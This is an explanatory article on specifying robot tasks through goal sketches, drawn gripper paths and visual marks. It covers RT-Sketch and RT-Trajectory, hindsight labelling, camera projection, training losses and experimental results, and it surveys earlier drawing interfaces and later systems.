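# Sketches, drawn trajectories and visual prompts as robot task specifications

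## What does it mean to give a robot a task by drawing?

A drawn specification is a drawing that tells a robot its task. A person may sketch how the scene should look at the end, trace a line over the robot's camera image to show how its gripper should move, or mark that image with arrows, circles and boxes. Engineers have guided remote vehicles with lines drawn on a screen since at least the early 1990s. Since 2023, researchers have also trained robot policies to take drawings as input, mostly for robot arms that handle household objects. A policy is a learned program that computes the robot's next movement from its sensor readings and the task specification.

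People usually specify robot tasks in language. Li, Gong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robotic Visual Instruction* that words describe exact positions, directions and distances poorly, that careful instructions get long, and that talking to a machine is inappropriate in a library or a hospital. The first two objections apply to both spoken and typed instructions, but the third applies only to speech, since typing is as silent as drawing.

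### One task in five formats

Suppose a person wants a robot to put a cup on a kitchen shelf. The cup is on the counter among other dishes, and the shelf already holds a few jars.

The sentence "put the cup on the shelf" names the object and the destination. It does not specify where on the shelf the cup should stand, which way the handle should point, how the arm should get past the jars or, if there are two cups, which one to take. *RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of setting a dinner table, where an instruction to put out the utensils, the napkin and the plate does not specify how far the fork should lie from the plate. A person who cares about the spacing has to dictate distances in centimetres or correct the robot while it works.

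A goal image is a photograph of the scene in its desired final state, here the shelf with the cup already on it. It specifies the cup's position and orientation as far as the camera shows them. It also specifies the jars, the light on the wall and everything else in the frame, without indicating which details matter, and it doesn't show the route. Someone also has to take the photograph, which in a new kitchen may well mean putting the cup on the shelf first.

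A goal sketch is a line drawing of the same final scene, showing the edge of the shelf, the cup and perhaps the nearest jar. The jar's position relative to the cup is part of the task only if the person draws the jar. Rough lines give only rough positions, and the sketch does not specify the robot's route. Sundaresan and colleagues assume that a sketch shows recognisable outlines of the table edges, the drawer handles and the relevant objects, and that it adds nothing absent from the finished scene, such as scribbles or written notes.

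A drawn path is a line over the camera image that shows how the gripper or an object should move. For the cup, the line starts at the cup, rises past the jars and ends at a spot on the shelf, and small circles can show where the gripper should close and open. If there are two cups, the start of the line shows which one to move. But the drawing doesn't specify whether the cup should end upright or how far each point is from the camera. Li and colleagues also think drawing a path demands too much of users, who must imagine the arm's entire motion first.

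Marks are symbols with agreed meanings. In the scheme that Li and colleagues propose, a circle shows where to grasp, press or turn an object, and an arrow shows the object's movement from start to destination. Green, blue and pink indicate the first, second and third steps of a task, and numbers distinguish the arms of a two-armed robot. A single arrow from the cup to the shelf would specify the task of moving the cup there, though the robot would still have to work out the grip and the posture of the arm. Marks are quick to draw, but they work only if the person follows the same convention that the software uses.

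### Two axes of specification

Gu, Kirmani and colleagues (2023) built RT-Trajectory, a policy that follows paths drawn on its camera image. In their paper, *Robotic Task Generalization via Hindsight Trajectory Sketches*, they compare formats for specifying tasks along two axes. The first runs from under-specified, where many different outcomes would satisfy the instruction, to over-specified, where the instruction fixes details that are irrelevant to the task. The second separates formats that cover only the end state from formats that cover every state on the way there, which is roughly the difference between what to do and how to do it.

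| Format | Part of the task it covers | Amount of detail |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | End state | Under-specified: many final scenes satisfy it |
| Goal sketch | End state | Intermediate: the person selects the details |
| Goal image | End state | Over-specified: it includes irrelevant background |
| Marks | Start, destination and rough route of an object | Intermediate, given a shared convention |
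| Drawn path | Whole path | Intermediate: a coarse line |
| Video of the task | Whole path | Over-specified: every frame in full |

Gu and colleagues give the positions of the sentence, the goal image, the video and the drawn path. The position of the goal sketch follows from how Sundaresan and colleagues describe it, and the position of the marks follows from how Li and colleagues describe them.

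The table reflects typical use, but a long enough sentence can describe a route ("go round the left of the jars"), and a detailed colour sketch comes close to a photograph. The right amount of detail also depends on what the person wants. If only the cup's final place matters, a drawn path gives too much detail about the route and too little about the result. If the cup is full and has to pass a glass vase, the person might care most about the route, which even a detailed goal image leaves out.

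### Policies, demonstrations and conditioning

A policy runs in a loop, each time taking recent camera images and producing one small movement. The RT-Sketch policy, for example, takes six images at a time. It outputs seven numbers for the gripper (three for position, three for orientation, one for opening width), three for the robot's wheeled base, and one that selects between moving the arm, moving the base and stopping.

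Researchers usually train such policies by imitation learning. People operate the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the operator's commands at every moment, and each recording is called a demonstration. Gu and colleagues used about 73,000 demonstrations, covering 542 tasks with 17 kitchen items. These came from the dataset used to train RT-1, an earlier Google policy that takes its tasks as sentences.

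The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as ordinary supervised learning: the recorded observation is the question, the expert's action is the correct answer, and training adjusts the policy until its answers match the expert's as closely as possible. Sundaresan and colleagues write the quantity that training should make as large as possible as

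Σₙ Σₜ log π(aₜ | g, o₁, …, oₜ)

Here π is the policy, aₜ is the action the demonstrator took at time t, o₁ to oₜ are the images up to that time, and g is the task specification. The sums run over all demonstrations n and all their time steps, so the policy scores well when it assigns a high probability to what the demonstrator did. A policy that scores well on the demonstrations can still fail on a real robot. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that success also depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the robot meets when it acts.

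Conditioning a policy means giving it an extra input, g, which can be a drawing. Without g, a policy trained on 542 tasks could not tell from a picture of a can beside a closed drawer whether to lift the can or open the drawer. Text is the most common choice for g. It is also built into vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and text and produce robot actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) lists VLAs among the prominent examples of models that go directly from sensing to action.

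The choice between words and drawings affects generalisation as well as convenience. Gu and colleagues argue that a policy trained on sentences about picking and placing will probably cope with a new phrasing but will struggle to fold a towel, even where the arm moves in much the same way. A description of the new task resembles nothing in the training data, but the arm's path, drawn as a line across the image, may resemble much of it. This empirical claim is the main argument for conditioning on drawn paths, and it is separate from the question of which format people prefer.

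### Hindsight labelling

Behaviour cloning needs a specification for every demonstration, in the format that users will later supply. Sundaresan and colleagues had about 80,000 demonstrations and judged it impractical to draw a sketch for each. Hindsight labelling avoids this work. The researcher takes a finished recording and makes a specification that matches what the robot did.

Relabelling comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) traces it to work by Kaelbling in 1993 and explains that a robot's goal has no effect on how the world responds to its actions, so a record of an attempt at one goal can also serve as a record of an attempt at another. The most common version, Hindsight Experience Replay (2017), can replace the original goal with the state in which the attempt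 ended. If a robot was supposed to push a block to the left but pushed it to the right, the attempt becomes a good example of pushing right. *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (2019) applied relabelling to expert demonstrations to get more training data from them, and found that it improved behaviour cloning with goals.

One old dataset of robot demonstrations can supply training examples for several task formats. Suppose an operator steers the arm until the cup stands on the shelf, while a computer stores the camera images and the gripper's positions. The last image serves as a goal image for the task. A program that converts photographs into line drawings can turn that image into a goal sketch. Sundaresan and colleagues trained such a program with only 500 hand-drawn sketches of robot scenes, in addition to an existing collection of drawings. Plotting the stored gripper positions on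 the image gives a drawn path without anyone having to draw it.

A hindsight label describes a motion that has already happened, so the motion must have been physically possible. Users draw before anything has moved, and may draw something clumsy or impossible. Training on hindsight labels alone gives the policy no examples of such drawings.

### From a position in space to a point on the image

To plot the gripper's path, the computer has to convert positions in space into positions on the image plane, the flat surface of pixels onto which a camera projects the scene. The standard description is the pinhole model, which treats the camera as a single point through which all light passes. Let x be the distance of an object to the right of the camera's line of view, y its distance below that line, and z its distance in front of the camera. Its position on the image, measured from the centre,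 is then

u = f·x/z and v = f·y/z

where f is the focal length, the distance between the camera's centre and the image plane. *Computer Stereo Vision for Autonomous Driving* (2020) gives the same relation in vector form. In words: divide the sideways or vertical offset by the distance from the camera, and multiply by the focal length. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a gripper 0.2 metres to the right, 0.1 metres down and 1 metre away appears 120 pixels right of the centre and 60 pixels below it. At 2 metres, the same offsets give 60 and 30 pixels.

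Gu and colleagues apply this at every time step of a demonstration. The robot's joint sensors give the gripper's position relative to the robot's base. The researchers use the camera's known position and angle to convert this into x, y and z coordinates relative to the camera, then project those coordinates to a pixel. Straight lines between successive pixels form the path. The method requires a calibrated camera and assumes that the base and camera stay still throughout the recording.

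### Drawing interfaces before learned policies

The earlier interfaces did this conversion in the opposite direction, from a line on the screen to places in the world. A patent by Rahim (1992), *Vehicle remote guidance with path control*, describes a vehicle that sends camera images to a distant operator. A computer overlays the planned path on the image, like a stripe painted on the ground, and the operator changes or extends it with a cursor. The computer then maps points along the line to positions on the ground, and the vehicle drives through them.

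Kay (1995), in *STRIPE*, addressed driving when minutes pass between one image and the next, so that nobody can steer directly. The operator clicks a series of points on a single image. To locate them on the ground, the vehicle assumes that they lie on the plane beneath its wheels, starts driving, and repeats the calculation several times a second as the ground tilts. According to the Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Supervised TeleRobotics using Incremental Polyhedral-Earth geometry*, the plane fits each point better as the vehicle approaches it, so the estimate is accurate by the time it matters for steering. The system drove a converted army vehicle over varied terrain, but Kay reports, from anecdotal evidence, that novices found it very hard to place points at an intersection or off the road, and harder still when the camera's angle to the vehicle could change.

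Users can also draw the scene themselves instead of drawing on a photograph. In *Hand-Drawn Maps for Robot Navigation* (2002), Skubic, Blisard and colleagues had users outline the objects in an area on a handheld computer and then draw the robot's route among them. For each point on the route, the software calculates how sharply the route turns and in which of 16 directions nearby objects lie from the robot. The aim is to produce instructions such as "while there is an object on the right, move forward". These instructions depend on relative positions, so the map can be well out of scale.

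By 2010 the vocabulary of drawn commands had grown. In *Multimodal Interaction with an Autonomous Forklift*, Correa, Walter and colleagues gave a supervisor a tablet showing live views from the cameras of a 2,700-kilogram forklift. Circling a pallet tells the forklift to pick it up, and circling a patch of ground or a truck bed tells it to put the load there. The design also includes an X for a destination and a line for a route, but only the pallet commands worked at the time. The software classifies the stroke by its geometry, then applies hand-written rules to the objects that the forklift's laser sensors have detected around it. Twelve engineering students tried the tablet in what Correa and colleagues call an exploratory trial.

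Most of these robots drove on the ground, where a line on the image has an obvious meaning. Arms were harder to command by sketching. Users of another sketch interface from the same period, for a wheeled robot with an arm, found every kind of command easy except those for the arm.

In all of these systems, a programmer decided in advance what each stroke would do. Gu et al. and Sundaresan et al. instead feed the drawing to the policy as an image, stacked with the camera frames, and training on labelled demonstrations determines how it affects the movement. The policy can then combine a rough line with the current view and adjust the grasp to the object in front of it. However, the user can no longer check how the drawing was interpreted before the robot moves. The forklift's tablet showed the supervisor which task the software had queued in response to a stroke, and the supervisor could cancel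 it. With a policy that goes straight from pixels to movement, the user has to watch the arm to find out whether the drawing worked.

Some recent systems keep interpretation as a separate step, done by a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. *Mobile Robot Navigation Using Hand-Drawn Maps* (2025) uses a VLM to interpret route maps that people draw from memory, with handwritten landmark names. Li and colleagues use one to interpret arrows and circles. Their VLM describes the marked image in words and writes the code that calls the robot's movements, so a person has a chance to catch a misreading before the arm moves.

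## How does a robot learn to act on a sketch of the finished scene?

One way to use a goal sketch is to turn it into a realistic picture and pass that to a policy that already accepts goal images. Another is to train a policy on sketches directly. Sundaresan and colleagues chose direct training for RT-Sketch because they expected the image generators of the time to produce pictures that did not match the robot's camera images and to add details nobody had drawn. Cui and colleagues had compared sketches with photographs as robot goals in 2022 and found that photographs worked better, but they had not trained a policy on sketches, so it was still unknown how well such a policy would work.

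Direct training depends on hindsight labelling, with a program that turns the last frame of each of about 80,000 demonstrations into a sketch.

### Making 80,000 sketches from 500

Sundaresan and colleagues picked 500 final frames at random from the demonstrations and traced them with a stylus, in black lines on a white background. They drew the tabletop, the drawers and the relevant objects, but not the robot arm, which is usually still in view when a demonstration ends. One person made all the drawings, one per frame.

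Five hundred drawings are few for training an image network from scratch, so the researchers started with a network that already converted photographs into outlines. It had been trained on the public Contour Drawing Dataset, which has 1,000 stock photographs of objects, people and animals, with five outlines of each drawn by crowd workers. Without further training, the network missed details of the objects in robot images and drew irrelevant lines. After training on the 500 robot drawings, it produced sketches much closer to what a person would draw. The researchers also tried programs that fit pen strokes to each picture separately, but these take minutes per picture. Even at one minute each, 80,000 frames would take one computer almost eight weeks.

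The sketching program is a conditional generative adversarial network, which means two networks trained against each other. The generator G takes a photograph o and some random numbers z, and outputs a sketch. The discriminator D takes a photograph and a sketch, and estimates the probability that a person drew the sketch. Training pursues

min over G, max over D of: E[log D(o, g)] + E[log(1 − D(o, G(o, z)))]

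where g is a hand-drawn sketch and E is an average over the training examples. D is adjusted to make the sum large, which happens when it gives hand-drawn sketches high probabilities and generated ones low probabilities. G is adjusted to make the sum small, which happens when D mistakes its output for a person's drawing.

A second term, L₁, keeps the lines in the right places by adding up the pixel-by-pixel differences between the generated sketch and a hand-drawn one. For a photograph with K hand-drawn sketches g₁ to g_K, the complete loss is

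(λ/K) Σₖ L_GAN(o, gₖ) + minₖ L₁(o, gₖ)

where L_GAN is the adversarial part and λ sets its weight. The adversarial part averages over all K drawings, but the pixel part counts only the drawing closest to the network's output.

The loss takes the minimum difference across the five drawings of an image because five people who outline the same mug will put the rim in slightly different places, and all five drawings are valid. Suppose each drawing has n black pixels and no two drawings overlap. If the loss added up the differences from all five, an exact copy of one drawing would score 8n, because it differs by 2n pixels from each of the other four. A blank page would score only 5n, so the network would do best by drawing nothing. With the minimum, the exact copy scores 0 and the blank page scores n. This matters only for the stock photographs, since each robot image has a single drawing.

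### Mixing levels of detail

People draw with different amounts of detail, so Sundaresan and colleagues vary the goals during training. For each demonstration, the training program picks one of four versions of the last frame at random:

- the generated line sketch
- the line sketch with a blurred copy of the photograph laid over it, which adds rough colour
- an edge map, made with the Sobel operator, a standard formula that marks every pixel where the brightness changes sharply
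- the photograph itself

The program also varies the colour and thickness of the lines, and it shifts, stretches and tilts the sketches to imitate inaccurate drawing, as Sundaresan and colleagues show on their project page. These distortions apply to the whole picture, so a can to the left of an apple stays to its left, at a proportionate distance. A person drawing by eye makes a separate mistake for each object, but the training data contain few such mistakes because every sketch derives from a photograph of the finished scene.

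The resulting policy accepts a fairly loose drawing, as long as the relevant outlines are recognisable. Sundaresan and colleagues assume that the sketch has at least black lines. Colour is optional, and the lines need not match the camera image pixel for pixel.

### From the sketch to the arm

RT-Sketch is a modified RT-1. In RT-1, an image network called EfficientNet processes the last six camera images, and separate layers add the instruction sentence. This produces tokens, which are short lists of numbers, and a Transformer (the type of network also used in language models) computes the action from them. RT-Sketch removes the language layers. A sketch has the same width, height and three colour channels as a camera image, so RT-Sketch takes it as a seventh input image. The rest of the architecture is the same, but the researchers trained the policy from scratch.

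For each output number, such as the gripper's sideways movement, the policy chooses one of a fixed set of ranges. Behaviour cloning trains it to choose, at each step of a recording, the range that contains the operator's actual command. If the operator put an apple beside a can, the same sketch of the apple beside the can accompanies every step, from reaching for the apple to letting go of it.

This objective doesn't measure whether the final scene looks like the sketch. Reinforcement learning could in principle reward the resemblance directly, but Sundaresan and colleagues considered it hard to define a reward that measures how well a scene matches a drawing. RT-Sketch therefore learns to match sketches only to the extent that copying the operators' commands produces matching scenes.

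### Six skills on a real robot

Sundaresan and colleagues compared RT-Sketch with two policies trained on the same demonstrations. RT-1 takes a sentence as input. RT-Goal-Image has the same architecture as RT-Sketch but takes a photograph of the finished scene and trained only on photographs. All three ran on the Everyday Robot, a wheeled machine with an overhead camera and one seven-jointed arm.

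The six skills were moving one object near another, picking an object out of a drawer, opening a drawer, closing a drawer, knocking a can or bottle over, and standing one upright. Each of the three policies attempted 15 scenarios per skill, for a total of 270 trials with 16 different objects. Each scenario had a photograph of the starting scene, a photograph of the finished scene as a person had arranged it, a sentence and a set of sketches. Before each trial, an operator placed the objects to match the starting photograph, so every policy faced the same task.

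The first measure was the distance in pixels between the centre of the moved object and its centre in the goal photograph. An annotator chose the video frame in which the scene came closest to the goal and marked the centres by hand. Because the annotator used the closest frame rather than the last one, the measure excludes any damage the robot did afterwards.

| Skill | RT-1 (sentence) | RT-Sketch (sketch) | RT-Goal-Image (photograph) |
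|---|---|---|---|
| Move near | 5.43 | 3.49 | 3.89 |
| Pick from drawer | 5.69 | 4.77 | 4.74 |
| Open drawer | 4.51 | 3.34 | 4.98 |
| Close drawer | 2.69 | 3.02 | 3.71 |
| Knock over | 7.39 | 5.36 | 5.63 |
| Place upright | 7.84 | 5.08 | 4.18 |

RT-Sketch had the smallest error for three of the six skills, but the differences are small compared with the variation between trials, and the reported ranges of the three policies overlap for every skill. The error is the distance to a target position, but RT-1's instruction to move one object near another doesn't specify a side or a distance. Its error therefore reflects the vague instruction as well as the quality of the policy.

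The comparison with RT-Goal-Image is closer, since both policies receive the intended position. But RT-Sketch, unlike RT-Goal-Image, trained on four versions of each goal with added distortions, and this variety may have helped it apart from any advantage of line drawings. Training a policy on goal photographs with similar variety would separate the two effects.

For the second measure, 62 unpaid volunteers unfamiliar with the system watched videos of the trials, with 8 to 12 volunteers per skill. They did not know which policy they were judging. They rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), whether the robot had done what the sentence described and whether the objects had ended up where the picture showed them. For nearly all skills, each policy's average rating was between "agree" and "strongly agree".

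A later version of the paper adds significance tests. RT-Sketch's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the other policies for five of the six skills on the first question, and for four of the six on the second. Sundaresan and colleagues conclude that sketches cause no loss of performance on those skills. The tests show only that 15 trials per skill revealed no clear difference.

The policies differed in how often they kept going after they should have stopped. RT-Goal-Image repeated its grasps and placements excessively in 7 to 40 percent of trials, depending on the skill, compared with at most 13 percent for RT-Sketch and almost none for RT-1. The repetition sometimes led RT-Goal-Image to knock objects off the table or undo its own work. Sundaresan and colleagues attribute the difference to the detail in a photograph, because a policy trained to match one responds to tiny discrepancies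 that don't matter. In one trial, though, RT-Sketch also kept shifting a bag of crisps that was already in place until the bag pointed the wrong way.

Sketches were about as good as the alternatives on these ordinary tasks. RT-Sketch had a clearer advantage in separate tests with cluttered scenes and ambiguous sentences.

### How rough can the sketch be?

To find out how much detail the policy needs, Sundaresan and colleagues tested four kinds of goal on two of the skills, with five trials for each combination. The person drew free-hand sketches on a blank canvas beside a reference photograph, and traced sketches on a transparent layer over the photograph. The coloured sketches were tracings with the shapes filled in. Edge maps served as an upper limit, since nobody would draw that much detail by hand. The errors they reported are again in pixels.

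| Goal | Move near | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Free-hand sketch | 7.21 | 3.75 |
| Traced sketch | 3.49 | 3.34 |
| Traced sketch with colour | 3.45 | 2.48 |
| Edge map | 3.36 | 2.13 |

The figures for traced sketches are identical to those in the six-skill test, so they probably come from its 15 scenarios and not from five new trials.

Adding detail to a tracing made little difference. Colour and edge maps reduced the error somewhat on drawer tasks and hardly at all on tasks that involved moving objects, and the volunteers' ratings of the three did not differ significantly.

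Free-hand sketches did worse than tracings. Sundaresan and colleagues describe them as not far behind in precision, which is fair for the drawer tasks but not for the tasks where the robot moved objects. There, the error was twice that of a tracing and larger than the 5.43 pixels that RT-1 achieved from a sentence alone. The volunteers gave free-hand sketches an average rating of about 4, the middle of the scale, against nearly 7 for tracings, a difference that Sundaresan and colleagues found highly significant. In one drawer trial, the perspective and scale of the free-hand sketch were off, and the robot went for the wrong drawer.

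The six-skill results seem to rest on tracings of the finished scene, but a user at home has no photograph of that scene to trace. Sundaresan and colleagues reply that the robot's current view is always available as a guide. That view helps with drawing the counter and the drawers, but the user still has to draw the moved object in its new place by eye, at the right size for its distance from the camera. Everyday sketches would probably combine tracing and freehand drawing, and the experiments did not test that combination.

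Very sparse drawings also remained difficult. Sundaresan and colleagues blame changes in perspective and missing details, and suggest using stronger distortions during training.

### The can that stays on its side

RT-Sketch failed clearly at one of its six skills. When the task was to stand a fallen can or bottle upright, the robot usually moved it to the right place but left it on its side. The average error of 5.08 pixels does not reflect this failure, because the centre of a can may be in the right place whichever way the can points. The volunteers gave the robot low ratings for whether it had done the task. RT-1, by contrast, stood the can up but put it in the wrong place, and its error of 7.84 pixels was the largest in the experiment.

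On their project page, Sundaresan and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to give little weight to orientation because the generated training sketches sometimes lose an object's exact shape. In the later version of the paper, they give a different reason, which is that an imperfect sketch may not show the intended orientation at all.

Neither explanation is complete, because RT-Goal-Image failed in the same way. Its goals were photographs, which show a can's orientation as clearly as the camera allows, and it never trained on a generated sketch. The volunteers rated it below RT-Sketch on this skill. RT-1 learned to stand cans up from the same demonstrations, so they can't be the obstacle either.

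The remaining difference is that RT-1's instruction names the action. The word "upright" identifies a small group of demonstrations that involve turning an object. A policy with a picture as its goal has to infer from the shape of one small object that it should turn the object and not just move it. Both picture-based policies successfully knocked over standing cans, so they could respond to orientation in at least some tasks. Perhaps they had not learned to connect the small visual difference with the more elaborate movement.

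This account fits a test in which Sundaresan and colleagues put the language layers back and trained a policy that takes a sketch and a sentence together. Given only the sentence, the robot stood a can upright in the wrong place. Given only the sketch, it put the can in the right place but on its side. With both, it stood the can upright in the right place. Combining the two also helped the robot pick objects out of drawers. The researchers present these as initial demonstrations, but the results suggest that the policy takes the action from the words and the position from the drawing.

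The missing words may also explain another fault. RT-Sketch occasionally performed a skill it had learned in training instead of the one the sketch called for. According to Sundaresan and colleagues, it was biased towards directions of movement that were common in the demonstrations. If the difference between the sketch and the current scene is hard to read, a policy trained to predict the operator's most probable command will tend towards whatever operators did most often.

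The policy also sometimes moved the wrong object to the right place, for instance putting an orange beside the green can when the sketch called for a different object. Sundaresan and colleagues think this happened because the image-to-sketch network sometimes invented or dropped details, and the policy may have learned from those sketches that an object need not look much like its drawing. The rarest failure, choosing both the wrong object and the wrong place, occurred mostly with free-hand sketches.

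### Goal sketches after RT-Sketch

The final version of RT-Sketch, by Sundaresan and colleagues, appeared at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2024. Few researchers seem to have adopted its central idea since. Later robotics papers often use the word "sketch", but usually for something else. *Sketch-to-Skill* (Yu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) uses drawings of the arm's path to produce training demonstrations. In *Action-Sketcher* (2026), a sketch is a set of boxes and arrows that a model places on the camera image.

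*WorldSketch* (2026) is closer to a goal sketch. A VLM builds a simplified three-dimensional model of the task that describes an end state and omits what is irrelevant. For the task of opening a kitchen door, the model contains the door, its handle, its hinge and the angle the door should reach, while the rest of the kitchen is unlabelled volume to avoid. But no person draws the model, and a planning program computes the movement, so the method needs no policy trained on drawings.

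The nearest successor that accepts drawings from people may be *Interleave-VLA* (2025), a policy whose instructions can mix words and pictures. A user can insert a hand-drawn sketch or cartoon of an object mid-sentence, and the policy handles this well although its training data contained no such drawings. RT-Sketch, by contrast, needed a purpose-built set of 80,000 sketches. But in *Interleave-VLA* the drawing shows only which object the user means, not how the finished scene should be arranged.

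Researchers have put more effort into goal images that a model makes from a sentence. *SAGE* (2025) represents the scene as a graph of objects and their relations, plans a series of changes to that graph, and edits the camera image to show the result of each change. A policy then works towards these images in order. *GIFT* (2026) prompts an image model for a picture that shows the current scene on the left and the same scene after the task on the right.

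These methods resemble the route that Sundaresan and colleagues rejected, but start from a sentence instead of a sketch. One of the researchers' two objections is now weaker, because an editor that starts from the robot's own camera image can keep the camera angle, lighting and background. *GIFT* also includes a mechanism for preserving the structure of the original view. The other objection, about invented details, still applies. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) warns that an inaccurate goal image misleads the policy from the first step, so it judges goal images by whether the robot succeeds with them, not by how good they look.

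A goal image made from a sentence also may not show what the person wanted. If the instruction is to put a cup on a shelf, the image editor has to pick an exact spot that the person never chose. A drawing could specify that spot. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) does something similar for simulated robot scenes. Its image editor receives the current camera view and a marked copy of it, which can include orange guides showing how much space the objects should occupy at the end. The guides are a layout proposed by hand, based on the instruction and the sizes of the objects. The editor then produces a realistic picture of the finished scene. The guides serve much the same purpose as a goal sketch, but the policy never has to interpret a drawing.

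## How does a robot learn to follow a path drawn on its camera image?

Gu and colleagues built RT-Trajectory, a policy that takes a drawn path specifying the route, which a goal sketch leaves to the policy. As with RT-Sketch, a program made the training drawings by hindsight labelling, but no network had to learn how people draw because the robot had recorded its gripper's position at every step.

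### From a recording to a coloured line

The program plots the recorded positions as a line on a blank image. A plain line doesn't show the direction of travel: a path from the counter to the shelf looks the same as one from the shelf to the counter. Gu and colleagues therefore store extra numbers in the line's colour. A digital colour consists of three values, for red, green and blue. At time step t of a demonstration with T steps, the program sets

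red = (t + 1)/T

green = (hₜ₊₁ − h_min)/(h_max − h_min)

where h is the gripper's height relative to the robot's base, and h_min and h_max are the lowest and highest values on the scale. Red rises to 1 over the demonstration, so the line gets brighter from start to end. Green rises with the gripper's height. Gu and colleagues trained a 2D version of the policy with only the red shading, and a "2.5D" version with both.

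The formula for green does not specify whether h_min and h_max are the limits of one demonstration or of the whole dataset. If each demonstration had its own limits, a movement at counter height and the same movement at chair height would get identical colours. With shared limits, each shade of green corresponds to one height, so a user can request a height by choosing its shade.

The line also has to show where the gripper closes and opens. The program works this out from two numbers, the finger position p̂ that the robot commands and the position p that its sensor measures. Both increase as the gripper closes. With nothing between the fingers, p catches up with p̂. If a cup is in the way, the fingers stop early and a gap remains. The program treats the gripper as holding something when

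p̂ₜ − pₜ > 0 and p̂ₜ > ε

where the threshold ε excludes commands that leave the gripper open. If this condition is false at step t and true at step t + 1, the program draws a green circle at the gripper's position at step t. If it changes from true to false, the circle is blue.

### Encoding a five-step movement by hand

Suppose a robot moves a cup from the counter to a shelf in five steps. The camera has a focal length of 600 pixels, as in the earlier example, and points straight ahead from 1.3 metres above the robot's base. The height scale runs from 0.8 to 1.6 metres. In the table, x is the distance to the right of the camera, y is the distance below it and z is the distance in front of it. The pixel coordinates u and v are measured from the centre of the image, and v increases downwards.

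| t | Gripper | x, y, z (metres) | Pixel (u, v) | Height (metres) | Holding the cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above the cup | −0.2, 0.1, 1.0 | −120, 60 | 1.2 | No |
| 2 | At the cup | −0.2, 0.3, 1.0 | −120, 180 | 1.0 | No |
| 3 | Lifted | −0.2, −0.2, 1.0 | −120, −120 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 4 | At the shelf | 0.3, −0.1, 1.2 | 150, −50 | 1.4 | Yes |
| 5 | Withdrawn | 0.3, −0.3, 1.2 | 150, −150 | 1.6 | No |

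Both formulas use t + 1, so each piece of line probably takes its colour from its later end. In that case, the descent to the cup has red 2/5 = 0.4 and green (1.0 − 0.8)/0.8 = 0.25, which makes a dark brown. The lift has red 0.6 and green 0.875, and the move to the shelf has red 0.8 and green 0.75. The withdrawal has red 1 and green 1, which makes a bright yellow. In the 2D version, the same four pieces are increasingly bright shades of red.

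The gripper is empty at step 2 and holds the cup at step 3, so the green circle goes at (−120, 180). It still holds the cup at step 4 but not at step 5, so the blue circle goes at (150, −50).

This example also shows a weakness of drawing a whole movement on one flat image. The arm comes straight down to the cup and goes straight back up, so the lines for the descent and the lift overlap. If the program paints them in order, the lift hides the descent. Only the green circle and the policy's view of the arm then indicate that the gripper must go down first.

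### Stacking the drawing with the camera images

RT-Trajectory adds the drawing's three colour channels to those of each of the last six camera images, so each image has six channels. Each pixel of the line is therefore aligned with the part of the scene it covers. The first layer of the image network computes weighted sums over small patches across all six channels, so the network can learn to respond to combinations of drawing and scene, such as a green circle on the edge of a can.

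The image network had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but it had no weights for the three additional channels. Gu and colleagues set the new weights to zero. For one patch, the first layer computes

w · (camera pixels) + v · (drawing pixels), with v = 0 at the start

so the drawing initially has no effect, and the network processes camera images exactly as before. The weights v can still change, because the size of each adjustment depends on the input, and the input isn't zero where there is a line. The drawing gains influence as training finds that it helps to predict the operator's commands. It should help a great deal, since Gu and colleagues also removed the layers that process the instruction sentence. Nothing else tells this policy which task to do.

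The rest is behaviour cloning, as in RT-Sketch. The policy must infer from the camera images how far along the path the arm is. Training never measures the distance between the gripper and the line.

As a result, the policy follows the line loosely. In one trial, the robot failed to open a drawer by its handle, then gripped the drawer's edge and pulled it open. In another, the task was to push an office chair, and the drawn path closely resembled training paths for moving one object near another. The drawing called for an open gripper at the first point of contact, and the robot kept its gripper open there, so the policy was not simply replaying the most similar demonstrations.

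Loose following is a disadvantage when the route itself matters, as when a user draws a path for carrying a full cup around a glass vase. The user cannot mark a stretch of the line that the robot must follow exactly. Gu and colleagues leave that feature for future work.

### Drawing a path for the robot

The drawing interface shows the robot's current camera image. The user drags the mouse to draw the path, then clicks to add markers where the gripper should close or open. For the 2.5D version, the user can also select pixels and enter heights for them. The software assigns each height to the nearest point of the path and interpolates between those points.

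If a user enters a height of 1.0 metres at the cup and 1.4 metres at the shelf, the path rises steadily between them. If the cup has to clear some jars on the way, the user must enter a third height at the top of the lift. The user needs to know these heights in metres, which a camera image doesn't provide.

A robot can succeed or fail at the same task depending on how the path is drawn. Gu and colleagues found that a robot placing an apple on a raised stand did better when the drawn path rose above the stand and then came down onto it. They compare this to prompt engineering, the practice of rewording a request to a language model until it works.

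To prepare their tests, the researchers tried drawings for each scene on a separately trained copy of the policy, up to a set number of trials. They saved the first drawing that worked, or the last one if none did, and then tested other copies of the policy with the saved drawings. The 2.5D version succeeded in 67 percent of trials on skills absent from its training. This is a fair measure of what the policy can do with a good drawing, but a person's first attempt would probably succeed less often.

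### A line that replaces the model's own plan

RT-Trajectory needs a drawing to act. MolmoAct (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025), a later VLA from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, normally plans its own path from a sentence. The user can replace that path with a drawn one.

At each step, MolmoAct takes a camera image I and an instruction T. It first generates d, a rough map of how far away things are. Next comes τ, the path it plans for the gripper across the image, and finally the action a:

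p(d, τ, a | I, T) = p(d | I, T) · p(τ | I, T, d) · p(a | I, T, d, τ)

The last factor means that the action depends on the planned path as well as on the image and the words.

A path consists of one to five points joined by straight lines. The first point is the gripper's current position and the last is its position at the end of the task, with up to three points evenly spaced in time between them. This is much coarser than an RT-Trajectory drawing. Recordings in the dataset that Lee and colleagues collected last 112 steps on average. At the start of such a recording, the points are about 28 steps apart, so the path leaves out any detour that fits between two of them.

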